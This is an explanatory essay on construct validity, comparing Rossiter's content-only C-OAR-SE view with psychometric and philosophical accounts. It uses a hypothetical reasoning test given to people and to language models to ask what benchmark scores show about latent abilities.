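# Construct validity in measuring latent abilities: reasonable definitions and true claims

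## What does it mean to say that a test measures an ability?

Construct validity is the degree to which a test's scores measure the attribute it was designed to measure. Psychologists introduced the term in the 1950s for tests of personality and ability, and researchers who test AI systems have since adopted it. Reasoning, reading comprehension and spatial skill are latent abilities, which means nobody can observe them directly. Testers watch people perform tasks and infer the ability from their performance. That inference can be wrong, and testing specialists still disagree about how to show that it is correct.

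Suppose a 40-item test has the word "reasoning" on its cover. In some items, the test-taker has to find the next number in a series, such as 2, 6, 12, 20. Others are analogies, and others are syllogisms, in which the test-taker has to decide whether a conclusion follows from two premises. Each correct answer earns one point. Researchers give the test to a few hundred adults and then to several language models, the text-producing AI systems behind chatbots. An adult named Ana gets 31 items right, and one of the models gets 36.

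The word "reasoning" can now refer to four different things. The construct is the attribute the authors have in mind. The construct definition is their statement of what belongs to it, for instance "the ability to work out what follows from given information, whatever the subject". The measure consists of the 40 items and the one-point rule, and the score is Ana's 31. Any of these can change while the others stay the same. The authors could tighten the definition without changing any items, or replace the syllogisms with logic puzzles under the same definition.

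Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, described a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". Defining such an attribute does not imply that it exists, since a researcher could define an ability that nobody has. Saying that Ana has more of the ability than her brother adds the claim that some real attribute fits the definition. Hoyle, Borsboom and Tay (2025), in *Measuring Constructs*, widen the definition to cover groups, organisations and situations as well as people. Neither definition covers machines, so testing a language model for an ability already stretches the idea.

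A test's name can also mislead people about what it measures. Two tests called "reasoning" may have little in common, and psychologists call it the jingle fallacy to assume that they measure the same thing because they share a name. The jangle fallacy is to assume that tests with different names measure different things, when a "reasoning" test and a "problem solving" test may measure much the same thing.

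### Reliability and the kinds of validity

Reliability concerns how much of the variation in scores is noise. In classical test theory a person's true score is the expected value of her observed score, roughly the average she would get over many sittings if she forgot the test after each one. Across a group of people,

reliability = variance of true scores / variance of observed scores

If the adults' scores have a variance of 50 and their true scores a variance of 40, the reliability is 40/50, or 0.8. But a true score can reflect something other than the ability the test is meant to measure. For example, if the time limit were so tight that only fast readers finished, scores would be consistent from one week to the next but would largely reflect reading speed.

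Validity concerns what a test's scores measure. Content validity is how well the items represent the construct as defined. For the reasoning test, judges would ask whether series, analogies and syllogisms cover the definition of reasoning, and one might object that no item requires weighing uncertain evidence. They can settle this by comparing the items with the definition, before anyone takes the test.

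Criterion evidence comes from an outcome outside the test. Test developers might check whether scores predict marks in a logic course a year later (predictive validity) or agree with a teacher's ratings collected the same week (concurrent validity). The weakness of this evidence is the criterion, which may be less trustworthy than the test. Cronbach and Meehl recall that Binet's intelligence scale first won acceptance because children's scores tended to agree with their teachers' judgements. By the 1950s, psychologists trusted the test more than the teachers. If a child had an IQ of 135 and three teachers called him stupid, psychologists looked for what had distorted the teachers' view.

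Convergent evidence would be a high correlation between scores on the 40 items and scores on other tests of reasoning, such as puzzles with abstract figures. Discriminant evidence would be a low correlation with tests of something else, such as vocabulary or typing speed. If the "reasoning" score correlated more strongly with vocabulary than with the puzzles, there would be reason to doubt that the test measures reasoning.

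Construct validity, the degree to which scores can count as measuring the construct, is harder to define, and accounts differ on what it requires. Cronbach and Meehl think it is at issue whenever nobody accepts any single criterion or pool of content as fully adequate. They imagine a test X that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. If the tester reports only the correlation, there is nothing to dispute, but if she says that X measures proneness to anxiety, someone else can reply that it measures academic ambition, and further findings become relevant. In the invented data, X correlates 0.68 with an established anxiety scale and hardly at all with social class or vocational aims, which makes ambition a poor explanation. The claim that a test measures reasoning is also an interpretation of its scores, with rival interpretations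 to consider.

### Two models of how scores relate to an attribute

None of these definitions fixes how the ability and the item scores hang together. Psychometricians, the statisticians of testing, mostly work with two models. In a reflective model the attribute causes the item scores:

x_i = λ_i·η + ε_i

Here x_i is a person's score on item i and η (eta) is her level of the ability. The loading λ_i (lambda) is how many points the expected score on that item rises when the ability rises by one unit. The error term ε_i (epsilon) covers everything else that affected the answer, such as a lucky guess or a misread digit. For items with only right and wrong answers, psychometricians usually replace the straight line with an S-shaped curve for the probability of success, but they still model the answer as depending on the ability.

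Nobody can check this equation on a single item, because η is unobserved. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden explain in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* that it is tested indirectly, through the pattern of scores on many items. If the errors are independent of one another and of the ability, and the items and the ability are scaled to a variance of 1, the correlation between two items must equal the product of their loadings, λ_i·λ_j. Loadings of 0.7 and 0.6 predict a correlation of 0.42. Among people with the same ability, the correlation should be zero. Hoyle and colleagues illustrate this with a mercury thermometer, a digital thermometer and people's own sense of warmth in one room. The three readings rise and fall together because each depends on the temperature, and none affects the others.

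In a formative model the item scores make up the attribute:

η = Σ w_i·x_i

The w_i are weights. If every weight is 1, the attribute is the number of correct answers. Many versions add a residual term for whatever the items leave out.

Socioeconomic status is the standard example of a formative model. Stenner, Burdick and Stone (2008), in *Formative and Reflective Models*, build it from education, occupational prestige, income and neighbourhood. A man who finishes four years of college gains status even if his job, pay and address stay the same. In contrast, holding a match to a thermometer raises the reading without warming the room. Removing income from the index changes what "status" means, whereas removing one of three thermometers makes the measurement less precise but still a measurement of temperature. *Indexing vs. Measuring*, a later note on the same distinction, proposes reserving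 the word "measuring" for reflective models and calling the formative procedure "indexing".

Suppose Ana takes a weekend course in number series and her test score rises from 31 to 36. If reasoning is the sum of the item scores, her reasoning has improved by five points by definition. If reasoning is a cause of the item scores, the course may have improved her reasoning or only her skill at number series. Researchers can investigate which by checking her scores on the analogies and syllogisms, since a gain in reasoning should raise those too.

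The choice of model therefore determines whether a researcher is claiming that the latent variable exists. Borsboom and colleagues argue that the reflective model makes sense only if the latent variable is real, since something must exist to cause anything. Socioeconomic status, by contrast, can be a useful summary of its indicators without existing apart from them.

We cannot tell from the scores alone which model is right. Stenner and colleagues describe a 1979 analysis of nine facts about each of 490 people on parole, including whether they had a high school diploma and whether they planned to live with a spouse or children. The Rasch model is a standard model for tests with right and wrong answers, and the data fitted it fairly well overall, although some items were unstable. The analysts spoke of a latent trait that might be called the ability to complete parole without violations. But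 a diploma is unlikely to be an effect of that ability, and looks much more like one of the things that together make up a person's prospects.

Another possibility, raised by Hoyle and colleagues, is that the items of a quiz are a sample from a larger pool of knowledge. Inferring the construct from the score is then ordinary statistical generalisation and involves no hidden cause. Brauer, Day and Graham, in *What Kind of Thing Is Your Construct*, add the "measurement fiction", a label for things that correlate without any single cause. The 40-item test could turn out to be any of these.

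### How the idea of validity changed

The oldest formulation still in use is from Truman Kelley, who wrote in 1927 that the problem of validity is whether a test really measures what it purports to measure. According to Shaw and Crisp (2011), in *Tracing the evolution of validity in educational measurement*, testers of that period judged this by correlating scores with some outside criterion, and in 1946 J. P. Guilford could write that a test "is valid for anything with which it correlates". A committee of the American Psychological Association introduced construct validity in 1954 alongside the predictive, concurrent and content kinds, and Cronbach and Meehl developed the idea a year later. In 1989 Samuel Messick reunited the kinds by defining validity as one overall judgement of how well evidence and theory support the inferences and actions that people base on scores. Borsboom, Mellenbergh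 and van Heerden, in *The concept of validity*, instead hold that a test is valid if the attribute it is meant to measure exists and variations in that attribute cause variations in the scores. The marketing scholar John Rossiter based validity on expert judgement of content alone. Rigdon, Preacher and colleagues (2011) sum up his position as holding that all empirical evidence is irrelevant to evaluating a measure.

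### Benchmarks, capability evaluations and labels

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI systems. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviews 445 benchmarks for language models and treats each one as a task and a metric that together represent a "phenomenon". In GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give short answers to the problems, and the metric is an exact match with the correct answer. The phenomenon corresponds to the construct, and the task and metric make up the measure.

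A capability evaluation is any test, benchmark or not, that someone uses to decide what an AI system can do. The 40 items are a benchmark when someone uses them to rank models in a league table. They also become a capability evaluation when a company uses the scores to decide whether a model reasons well enough to check contracts.

People often say that such tests measure "reasoning", and Bean and colleagues put 18.5% of the benchmarks they reviewed under that heading. The model's 36 points show only that it answered 36 of these 40 items correctly under these conditions. Readers mainly want to know how the model will do elsewhere, and they can infer an answer from the everyday meaning of "reasoning", because a person who reasons well can usually follow an unfamiliar argument or spot a contradiction in a lease.

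It is reasonable to want to infer more from a test than performance on its own items. Cronbach and Meehl remark that a counsellor often has to predict behaviour in situations where nobody has computed a correlation with the test, and that she needs a fairly general construct to do so. But the prediction needs support, and naming the test after an ability provides none. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that students take without calculators. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a high score would not predict how well a model handles larger numbers. A model may also have seen the items and their answers in its training text, in which case a correct answer could be recall.

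Ana's score of 31 and the model's 36 are on the same scale, but we can conclude from them that the model reasons better only if the items measure the same thing in both. What must be established before we can call this a test of reasoning? It may be enough for the authors to define reasoning sensibly and for competent judges to confirm that the items match the definition. Or the authors may also have to show that some real ability, in Ana and in the model, fits the definition and produces the scores.

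## Why did Rossiter hold that expert judgement is enough?

John Rossiter, a marketing professor at the University of Wollongong in Australia, held that a measure is valid if its items match a sensible definition. He developed this view for questionnaires about brands, companies and advertisements, and later recommended it for all of social science.

Rossiter was reacting to a procedure that Gilbert Churchill set out for marketing researchers in 1979. Researchers write a pool of items, give them to a sample of people, drop the items whose scores do not correlate with the others, and check the total against other scales. To decide which items to drop, they use coefficient alpha, which is close to 1 when item scores rise and fall together. Rossiter (2002), in *The C-OAR-SE procedure for scale development in marketing*, complained that a high alpha had become a substitute for validity. In a well-known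 handbook of marketing scales, alpha was the only evidence for slightly more than one scale in ten.

One of his examples is a three-item scale of buying intention with an alpha above 0.90. Customers answer whether they will choose the firm the next time they need the service, whether they would have chosen it during the past year, and whether they will choose it in the next year. Their answers correlate strongly, but the questions differ, and a researcher interested in buying intention could have asked only the first.

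### The six steps

C-OAR-SE is Rossiter's replacement for Churchill's procedure. The letters stand for construct definition, object, attribute, rater, scale and enumeration.

Rossiter requires a construct definition to name an object, an attribute and a rater. "Service quality" is only an attribute. IBM's service quality as its customers perceive it is one construct, and its service quality as its managers perceive it is another. Salespeople who rated their own customer orientation on a nine-point scale averaged about 8, while industrial customers gave them about 6. Rossiter grants that salespeople tend to overrate themselves, but on his theory the two sets of ratings still measure two constructs.

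The next step is to decide what kind of object it is. Coca-Cola is a single thing that everyone recognises, so one phrase can represent it in the items. Carbonated soft drinks are a collection, so the questionnaire needs separate items for colas, other soft drinks and mineral water. Capitalism is harder to represent because the word makes some people think of free enterprise and others of profit-seeking or material goods. Each of those components needs its own items.

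Classifying the attribute is usually the hardest step. In 2002 Rossiter distinguished three types. A concrete attribute, such as how likable an advertisement is, means the same to nearly everyone and needs only one item. A formed attribute, such as social class, follows the formative model. An eliciting attribute, a trait or state inside a person, follows the reflective model. To find the components of a formed attribute, a researcher might interview 20 of the people who will later do the rating and keep the components that at least a third mention. Experts then approve the list.

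The rater can be an individual describing herself, a panel of experts, or a group such as a sample of customers. This choice largely determines how to estimate the precision of the scores. With 25 customers, a percentage has a margin of error of up to 20 points in either direction at the usual 95% confidence level. With 500, the margin falls to 4 points.

Writing the items then mostly means combining objects with attributes. If customers rate IBM on eight components of service quality, the scale has eight items, and if they rate three IBM branch offices, it has 24. Rossiter wants researchers to test the wording on people who think aloud as they answer. He also rejects the common agree–disagree format. Someone who strongly disagrees with "I never attend social events" may attend all or just many of them, or may only want to stress that "never" is wrong.

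The last step, enumeration, sets the scoring rule, which has to follow from the construct's definition. One index of social class gives education and occupation double weight because they are the more important components in its definition of class. Rossiter thinks a researcher who took the weights from correlations in the data would be using statistics to define the construct.

Much of this would improve the 40-item reasoning test. Its developers would have to say whose reasoning they mean. The object is part of the construct, so the reasoning of adults and the reasoning of language models would be two constructs. They would also have to defend their weights. If the test had 20 number series, 10 analogies and 10 syllogisms, the one-point rule would give number series twice the weight of analogies or syllogisms, and nothing in the definition justifies that.

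### From construct to measure to score

Rossiter (2011), in *Marketing measurement revolution*, pictures measurement as a chain. It runs from the construct as the researcher defines it, through the measure, to the scores that people get. Churchill's procedure compares scores with other scores, and Rossiter objects that a researcher can complete it without asking whether the items match the definition. He himself looks only at the link between construct and measure, and he calls the scores completely irrelevant to a measure's validity. His argument can be set out in five steps:

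1. A construct is a definition that a researcher has chosen.
2. A definition can be "reasonable or unreasonable", but it cannot be "true or false".
3. To validate something is to show that it is true. So nobody can validate a construct, and the term "construct validity" is a misnomer.
4. A measure is valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure, which is the construct as defined.
5. A measure is therefore valid to the extent that its content means the same as the definition, and a competent speaker of the language can judge this by comparing the two.

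Even if the definition of an ability cannot be false, Rossiter's last step does not follow. He writes that a measure has high validity "only if its content closely represents the content of the defined construct". This makes matching content necessary for validity, but his conclusion requires it to be sufficient. The difference hardly matters when measuring a customer's beliefs. If she understands a question about whether a company has convenient business hours and answers honestly, her answer shows what she believes. The difference does matter for the reasoning test, because its syllogisms could match the definition perfectly while people answered them by picking whichever conclusion sounded believable. Those people would do well if the believable conclusions happened to be the valid ones.

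Rossiter's own equation for scores would close this gap if it held:

observed score = true score + measure-induced distortion + rater error

Rossiter argues that a measure with highly valid content produces little or no distortion, which comes from items or answer scales that fail to convey the construct. He also argues that people rarely make mistakes when they answer such a measure. He concludes that the observed score should be the true score. But this is a prediction about how people behave, and it could be wrong for a particular measure.

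Rossiter asks for "high" content validity, which he suggests means an overlap in meaning of at least 80 percent. The figure comes from research on how people understand expressions of probability, which found that the average person took "high" to mean just over 80 percent. No evidence connects it with how well measures work. Rossiter says that anyone familiar with a thesaurus and a standard technique for rating the connotations of words could quantify the overlap, but he calculates no percentage for the three published scales he criticises. In practice, the researcher makes a reasoned case and readers accept or reject it.

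In 2002 Rossiter wanted a group of experts to ratify the researcher's classifications. By 2011 he thought that "any verbally intelligent expert speaker of the language" could judge the match for all but the deepest psychological constructs, with help from one or two colleagues if unsure. He did not require knowledge of the field, and thought that skill in statistics might even be a liability. This follows from his conclusion, because if validity is sameness of meaning, the expertise that counts is expertise in language.

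### His case against scores

Rossiter also gives reasons, independent of the five-step argument, for distrusting scores. When a researcher designs a new scale because she thinks the old one is poor, the usual check for convergent validity still requires the two to correlate highly. If they do, the correlation does not show which of them is valid. James Lumsden, an early mentor of Rossiter's in psychometrics, joked that checking convergent and discriminant validity together seems to require "that a test have an identical twin of the opposite sex". In 2002 Rossiter described a service quality questionnaire for family-planning clinics in which 40 percent of the items covered things that earlier research had found important to clients. He considered its content better than that of the standard questionnaire, yet scores on the two correlated very highly.

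Prediction can also be a misleading test of a measure. Rossiter takes the true correlation between attitudes and later behaviour to be about 0.4, based on a review of many studies. A researcher could get a higher correlation by adding items about what people intend to do, but her scale would then no longer measure attitude alone. Rossiter concludes that a good measure's correlation with behaviour should be close to the true one, rather than as high as possible. He admits that marketing researchers hardly ever know the true correlation, since they usually have to estimate it with imperfect measures.

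Rossiter is harshest about factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying variables behind many correlated scores. In the 1960s, J. Scott Armstrong ran it on random numbers and got factors that he could write up plausibly before revealing the source of the data.

These examples show that an impressive statistic does not make a measure valid, not that statistics are irrelevant. If scores on the 40 items were unrelated to scores on any other reasoning test, the authors would need to explain why, even though a high correlation would not have proved them right.

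Rossiter himself treats weak correlations as the kind of result that a bad measure produces. One of the scales that he criticised in 2011 was supposed to show how well travel agents know their customers' needs. Its scores correlated only 0.16 with customer satisfaction, and he blamed the poor content of the items for this "surprisingly weak" result. Another was a scale of corporate culture whose components correlated with innovation at 0.25 or less. He found such low correlations implausible because the two sets of items covered much the same thing. In both cases he had already found fault with the items by reading them.

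### What changed between 2002 and 2011

In 2002 Rossiter still required statistics for eliciting attributes. The items for such an attribute are a sample of its effects, and the researcher has to show that one trait causes those effects. He asked for an alpha of about 0.8 and a coefficient beta of about 0.7. Both come from splitting the items into halves in every possible way and measuring how well the halves agree. Alpha is the average and beta is the lowest. Rossiter wanted beta as well because alpha can be high even when a scale mixes unrelated groups of items. The reasoning test would probably have needed these checks, since he classed quantitative ability and general mental ability as eliciting attributes.

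By 2011 he had dropped this requirement and rejected the reflective model altogether. He again argues from the definition. If a disposition causes five kinds of behaviour and the researcher has defined it by those five, her measure must include them all. She may not draw a random sample from them, or delete some because their scores don't correlate with the rest. Rossiter concludes that, for the purposes of measurement, every abstract attribute is formed from its components. He adds that pursuing high internal consistency always lowers content validity.

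This is a good argument for covering the whole definition, but it does not address the causal claim. Rossiter still accepted in 2011 that some attributes, such as personality traits, cause observed behaviour. If a single reasoning ability causes people's answers, their scores on the series, the analogies and the syllogisms should correlate, whether or not the authors may delete the syllogisms. If the authors make the causal claim but ignore the correlations, they give up one way to discover that it is false.

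By contrast, Rossiter became stricter about retesting. In 2002 he dismissed it, partly because even a worthless measure can give the same scores twice. In 2011 he required stable scores over a short interval, with a minimum repeat rate of 0.8, arguing that nobody can trust a single study that uses an unstable measure.

### The market orientation scale

Rossiter's strongest example is a scale that John Narver and Stanley Slater published in 1990. They defined a company's market orientation by five components: customer orientation, competitor orientation, coordination between departments, long-term focus and profitability. They began with items for all five, but dropped the last two components because their items did not form internally consistent factors. The final 15 items cover the other three, and later researchers adopted the scale in that form.

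A company that looks after its customers, watches its rivals and loses money every year could score very high on this scale, although it would lack part of market orientation as defined. If we count components, the scale covers three out of five, or 60 percent, well short of Rossiter's 80 percent. His complaint also doesn't depend on rejecting the reflective model. The definition names five components, so the measure should contain five, whether market orientation is a disposition of the company or something it achieves.

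The same thing could happen to the reasoning test. If the syllogisms did not fit statistically with the other items, its developers could delete them and get a higher alpha. People would still call it a test of reasoning, although it would no longer require anyone to judge whether a conclusion follows from two premises.

However, the low alphas that Narver and Slater found were also informative. Perhaps the items were badly written, or perhaps "long-term focus" covers several things that do not occur together in real companies. Narver and Slater could have written better items, or revised the definition and said so. Instead, they made the mistake of changing the measure while keeping the definition. Rossiter's rule would have prevented this, but it would also have given them no reason to ask why the items did not correlate.

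### The 2011 reply

Edward Rigdon, Kristopher Preacher, Nick Lee, Roy Howell, George Franke and Denny Borsboom answered Rossiter in the same issue of the *European Journal of Marketing*. They agree with much of his diagnosis. They think marketing researchers assume the reflective model out of habit and seriously undervalue content. Researchers who delete items until the rest correlate highly often measure only a small part of the construct they started with.

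They illustrate this by contrasting depression with thermometers. In a truly reflective set of thermometers, someone who knew the long-run average reading of one would not need to check another. But a clinician who knows exactly how well a patient sleeps still wants to know whether he is planning suicide. The two items correlate, but neither can replace the other, so treating them as interchangeable can mislead.

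Rigdon and colleagues also allow that C-OAR-SE may be a useful guide where a researcher is free to define a construct by theory or expert opinion. They object to imposing it everywhere, which in their view replaces one dogma with another. They blame editors, reviewers and researchers for turning Churchill's procedure into a ritual. They do not blame Churchill, who explicitly told researchers to go back to their theory when the items and the definition do not match.

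Their main example against Rossiter is a cheesemaker who kept failing to make varieties of cheese she had made successfully before. The microorganisms that turn milk into curd need particular temperatures and can die at the wrong one. She measured the milk with a thermometer she had every reason to trust. Then she accidentally dropped it into boiling water and noticed that it did not show the boiling point of water at her altitude. If scores could not be evidence against a measure, she could not have concluded from this reading that the thermometer was faulty, and so could not have explained why the cheese failed.

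Rossiter could reply that a thermometer is not a questionnaire. In 2002 he exempted findings from objectively measured data, such as till records of purchases, from his criticism. But comparing meanings would not have revealed the cheesemaker's problem, because an instrument can be the right kind of thing for measuring temperature and still give false readings. An ability test is more like the thermometer than an opinion survey. Ana can't judge how well she reasons with the authority a customer has about her own opinion of IBM, so the test could be wrong about Ana without her noticing.

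Rigdon and colleagues also ask what to do when experts disagree. C-OAR-SE has a workable answer when they disagree about scope. If one judge thinks that reasoning includes weighing uncertain evidence and another does not, they have two definitions, and each can have its own test. But judges may also disagree about whether people solve the number series by reasoning or by recalling patterns from school. Discussing the definition further will not settle that question, because the answer depends on what people do when they take the test.

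Agreement among the judges would not answer it either. In 2002 Rossiter treated agreement as a matter of precision. He used a published formula to calculate reliability for judges who sort things into three categories and agree 67 percent of the time on average. A panel of three would be 88 percent reliable, and a panel of 11 would be 100 percent reliable. The formula would give the same reliability for 11 judges who agreed because they shared a mistaken belief about how people solve number series.

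Rossiter can be accused of inconsistency for requiring stable retest scores. Rigdon and colleagues ask why retesting matters if expert agreement makes a measure valid, and why other empirical tests don't matter if retesting does. They add that retest scores are uninformative when the construct changes quickly. Rossiter explained that only a measure with high content validity can guarantee highly stable scores. Even in 2002, when he dismissed retesting, he said that people who change their answers for no good reason show that the items are ambiguous, which he called a content validity issue. In both versions, unstable scores are a reason to doubt a measure's content, so scores do bear on validity.

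Editors and reviewers regularly asked Rossiter to prove empirically that C-OAR-SE produces more valid measures. He refused because they wanted him to justify it with the procedures it was designed to replace. He compared this to asking for empirical proof in mathematics or logic. He was right that a high alpha or a high correlation with an older scale would have been a poor test of his method, but he proposed no other test that it could fail. Rigdon and colleagues objected that "impossibility of invalidation is a sign of faith, not scientific method".

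The dispute continued in the marketing journals. In 2012 Rossiter published a measure intended to distinguish brand love from brand liking, which he described in the title as both content-valid and predictively valid. This was consistent with his theory, which treats prediction as desirable for some measures but never essential. Aaron Ahuvia, Richard Bagozzi and Rajeev Batra, who had developed a brand love scale by psychometric methods, replied in 2014. In 2016 Nick Lee and John Cadogan criticised C-OAR-SE in an article about realism, the view that the things researchers study exist independently of how anyone defines them.

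### Abilities, motives and other things people cannot report

The publisher's description of Rossiter's 2011 book, *Measurement for the Social Sciences*, lists psychology and sociology among the fields to which C-OAR-SE applies, along with management and marketing. In his article of the same year, Rossiter summarises the book's distinction between "perceptual" constructs, such as beliefs about a company, which people can report on, and "psychological" constructs, such as repression, implicit attitudes and motives, which they cannot. On this view, it is pointless to ask people for help with the items for a psychological construct, so the researcher has to choose the items and defend them as a theorist.

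Relying on expert judgement gives the researcher the most authority when it is hardest to tell from the items what a test measures. Any English speaker can see that a question about waiting times is about waiting times, but nobody can see just by reading the instructions for a word-sorting task that how fast people sort the words reveals an implicit attitude. That depends on a theory of what happens in their minds while they sort, which could be false.

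Rossiter does not list reasoning ability among the psychological constructs, though it seems to belong there, since people can only report how well they think they reason. His 2011 article mentions ability tests only in a paragraph on norms, the population averages that psychologists compare an individual's score with.

Rossiter said more about abilities in his 2002 article, where he treated them as a special case. He complained that marketing researchers had borrowed their belief in long scales from ability testing, where there are sound reasons for it. Items on an ability test differ in difficulty and a person's capacity to answer them varies, so a single item cannot estimate that person's ability precisely. Marketing items should not differ in difficulty, and consumers need only basic literacy to answer them. Rossiter did not argue against this contrast in the 2011 article. His rejection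 of the reflective model there covers abilities only because it covers every abstract attribute.

It is also hard to say who the rater is on an ability test. If Ana rated her own reasoning, the construct would be her opinion of it, and if her teacher rated it, the construct would be the teacher's opinion. But on the 40-item test, Ana solves problems and someone marks her answers against a key. In Rossiter's equation, mistakes by the person answering are errors that a well-designed measure should nearly eliminate. But ability testers include hard items because some people will get them wrong.

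Rossiter's argument about coverage does apply to abilities. Judges can decide whether syllogisms belong to reasoning as the authors define it, whether the test leaves out something important and whether the weights make sense. A high alpha does not make up for failing on these points. But judges cannot tell from the items whether Ana got her 31 points by reasoning. They can at least remember what it is like to solve a number series themselves, but this helps less with the language model, which may arrive at its answers in a way that none of them would think of.

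## Can the definition of an ability be true or false?

Rossiter argues from the premise that a definition can be reasonable or unreasonable but never true or false. Whether that is right depends on the purpose of the definition, and people who define abilities are often doing more than choosing how to use a word.

### Kinds of definition

In a stipulative definition, someone says how they will use a word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) gives the example of "raimex", a made-up word for a rational, imaginative, experiencing being. Anyone who accepts this use of the word knows that raimexes are rational, and no study of raimexes could show otherwise. Rossiter's premise is correct for definitions of this kind. If a researcher announces that by "reasoning" she will mean working out what follows from given information, we can criticize her definition as vague but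 not as false.

There are good reasons to stipulate a definition. Peters and Crutzen, in *Knowing What We're Talking About*, argue that unclear concepts are central to psychology's problems with theory and measurement. They propose a way of publishing construct definitions so that other researchers can refer unambiguously to the one they mean. This would be useful even if nobody could say which definition was right.

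Other definitions can be true or false. A dictionary definition reports how people already use a word, and it is false if they don't use it that way. A real definition describes what a thing is. Someone who defined water as an element, for example, would be mistaken about water itself. John Locke distinguished the idea that the word "gold" stands for, such as a yellow, malleable body of a certain weight, from the hidden constitution that gives gold these properties. Chemists had to discover that constitution.

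Psychologists do not always make clear which kind of definition they are offering. In *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*, Borsboom mentions a study in which theorists, asked to define intelligence, each gave a slightly different answer. If they were all stipulating, they did not disagree, any more than two people disagree when they give their dogs different names. But psychologists do argue about how to define intelligence, which makes sense if they are trying to describe the same thing or find the most useful concept.

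The philosopher Rudolf Carnap called the search for a more useful concept explication. An explication replaces a vague concept with a sharper one, keeping the uses that matter and giving up others. Carnap judged explications by four criteria:

- similarity to the old concept
- exactness
- fruitfulness, which means that the concept helps scientists to state many general laws
- simplicity

His example was temperature. People first called things hot or cold, then compared them as warmer or colder, and eventually put them on a numerical scale. The scale is similar enough to the old concept to keep the name, and far more exact. It is also fruitful, partly because the volume of a gas changes in proportion to its temperature. Nobody could have established this by thinking about what "temperature" means.

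An explication is not true or false, so Rossiter could accept all of this and say that Carnap's criteria spell out what "reasonable" means. But then whether a definition is reasonable depends partly on evidence. Suppose one group of researchers defines reasoning as working out what follows from given information, and another adds the weighing of uncertain evidence. Both definitions are fairly clear and close to what people ordinarily mean by reasoning. If people who are good at one of these skills are usually good at the other, the broader concept could support generalisations about who learns quickly or spots a bad argument. If the two skills have little to do with each other, the broader concept would lump together people who differ in most of the ways that matter. Finding out which is the case requires evidence about how the skills are related in people, as well as a comparison of the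 definitions.

Even when experts reject a definition at a glance, they may be relying on evidence about people. For example, "the ability of people born on a Tuesday to complete number series" is exact and simple, but no expert would think it worth a test, because as far as anyone knows, people's day of birth makes no difference to how they solve number series.

Rossiter allows researchers no empirical help in defining a construct, except that they may pool experts' judgements when unsure. He could reply that experts draw on what they know about the world. They surely do, but then their judgements are only as good as the evidence behind them, and new findings could give the experts reason to revise them.

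### A definition should not add facts

Logicians traditionally require two things of a stipulative definition. One is that we can always get rid of the new word, by replacing any sentence that contains it with an equivalent sentence that does not. The other is that the definition must not let us prove anything new about the world. Suppose that L is our language before we add the word, and L+ is the language afterwards. Then

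for every sentence A of L: if A is provable in L+, A is already provable in L

As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it, nobody can make it true by stipulation that Mercury is larger than Venus.

Suppose we define a "strong solver" as anyone who answers at least 30 of the 40 items correctly. Ana, with 31, is a strong solver, and so is the language model with 36. "Strong solver" only means "scored at least 30", so calling Ana one adds nothing to what we know from her score. The definition would still be acceptable even if nobody scored that high and it applied to no one.

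The rule is stricter when a definition introduces a name for a particular thing. In ordinary logic, we first have to prove that exactly one thing fits the description. Otherwise we could let N be the largest whole number and conclude that there is a largest whole number.

The definition "reasoning is the single internal capacity that produces success on number series, analogies and syllogisms" implies that the same thing inside people produces success on all three tasks, and that nothing else does. Neither claim contains the word "reasoning", so we could have made both before anyone defined it, and they could have been false. Perhaps people solve number series with tricks they learned at school and syllogisms by picturing overlapping circles. If we accept the definition as a stipulation, a decision about how to use a word, we seem to have ruled this out without studying anyone.

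We could avoid the problem by weakening the definition so that "capacity" only means being able to do all three kinds of item. Anyone who can do them would then have it. But we would have to drop the words "single", "internal" and "produces", which make the definition interesting. Without them, the capacity couldn't explain why Ana succeeds, because having it would only mean that she can do the items.

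Rossiter's account of traits raises the same difficulty. He accepts that traits cause people's responses but insists that researchers must use theory, not empirical evidence, to classify an attribute as a trait. A theory about causes can be false, and putting it in a definition does not make it a matter of opinion.

### Separating the word from the fact

We can still name something before we know whether it exists, as long as we name it conditionally. The philosopher Saul Kripke used the example of Jack the Ripper. The police could give that name to the man who committed a certain series of murders, if one man committed them all. This fixes what the name refers to, but it gives them no reason to believe that they are looking for one man rather than two.

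Carnap found a general way to make this separation for terms such as "electromagnetic field". We can't point at an electromagnetic field, so we learn what the term means from the laws of physics, but these laws also help us predict what will happen. The philosopher Carl Hempel doubted that anyone could separate what the laws contribute to meaning from what they contribute to knowledge. Carnap did so in a 1959 lecture, using an idea from the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey. Psillos (2000) published the text of the lecture in *Rudolf Carnap's 'Theoretical Concepts in Science'*.

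Let R stand for reasoning, and let T(R) say that R is something internal to the test-taker that produces success on number series, analogies and syllogisms. Ramsey's idea was to replace the theoretical term with "something". This gives what philosophers call the Ramsey sentence:

∃X T(X)

In words, something inside the test-taker produces success on all three kinds of item. Carnap then put the name back with a conditional, now known as the Carnap sentence:

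∃X T(X) → T(R)

In words, if anything plays this role, we call it reasoning. The two sentences together are equivalent to T(R). If something plays the role, and whatever plays it is reasoning, then reasoning plays it, which is T(R). Conversely, if reasoning plays the role, then something does, and any conditional whose "then" part is true is true. So Carnap could split the definition into two parts without losing any of it.

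He also showed that the conditional tells us nothing about the world. If we replace R in it with "something", we get

∃Y (∃X T(X) → T(Y))

This says that there is something that plays the role if anything does. It is true whatever people are like. If something plays the role, we can choose that thing as Y. If nothing does, the "if" part is false, so we can choose anything as Y.

The Ramsey sentence, however, has the same observable consequences as T(R), so any test result that would count against the original definition also counts against the claim that something plays the role. Experts can stipulate the conditional, but they need evidence to support the Ramsey sentence. They need it separately for people and for language models, because something could play this role in Ana while nothing does in the model.

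The word "single" adds a claim of uniqueness, because ∃X means only that at least one thing plays the role. If two different capacities each produced success on all three kinds of item, Carnap would have let the name stand for one of them without specifying which, since he wanted scientists to be able to make the meaning more specific as they learned more. The philosopher David Lewis thought the name would then refer to nothing. Anyone who defines reasoning as the single capacity that produces this success is following Lewis and needs evidence that there is only one.

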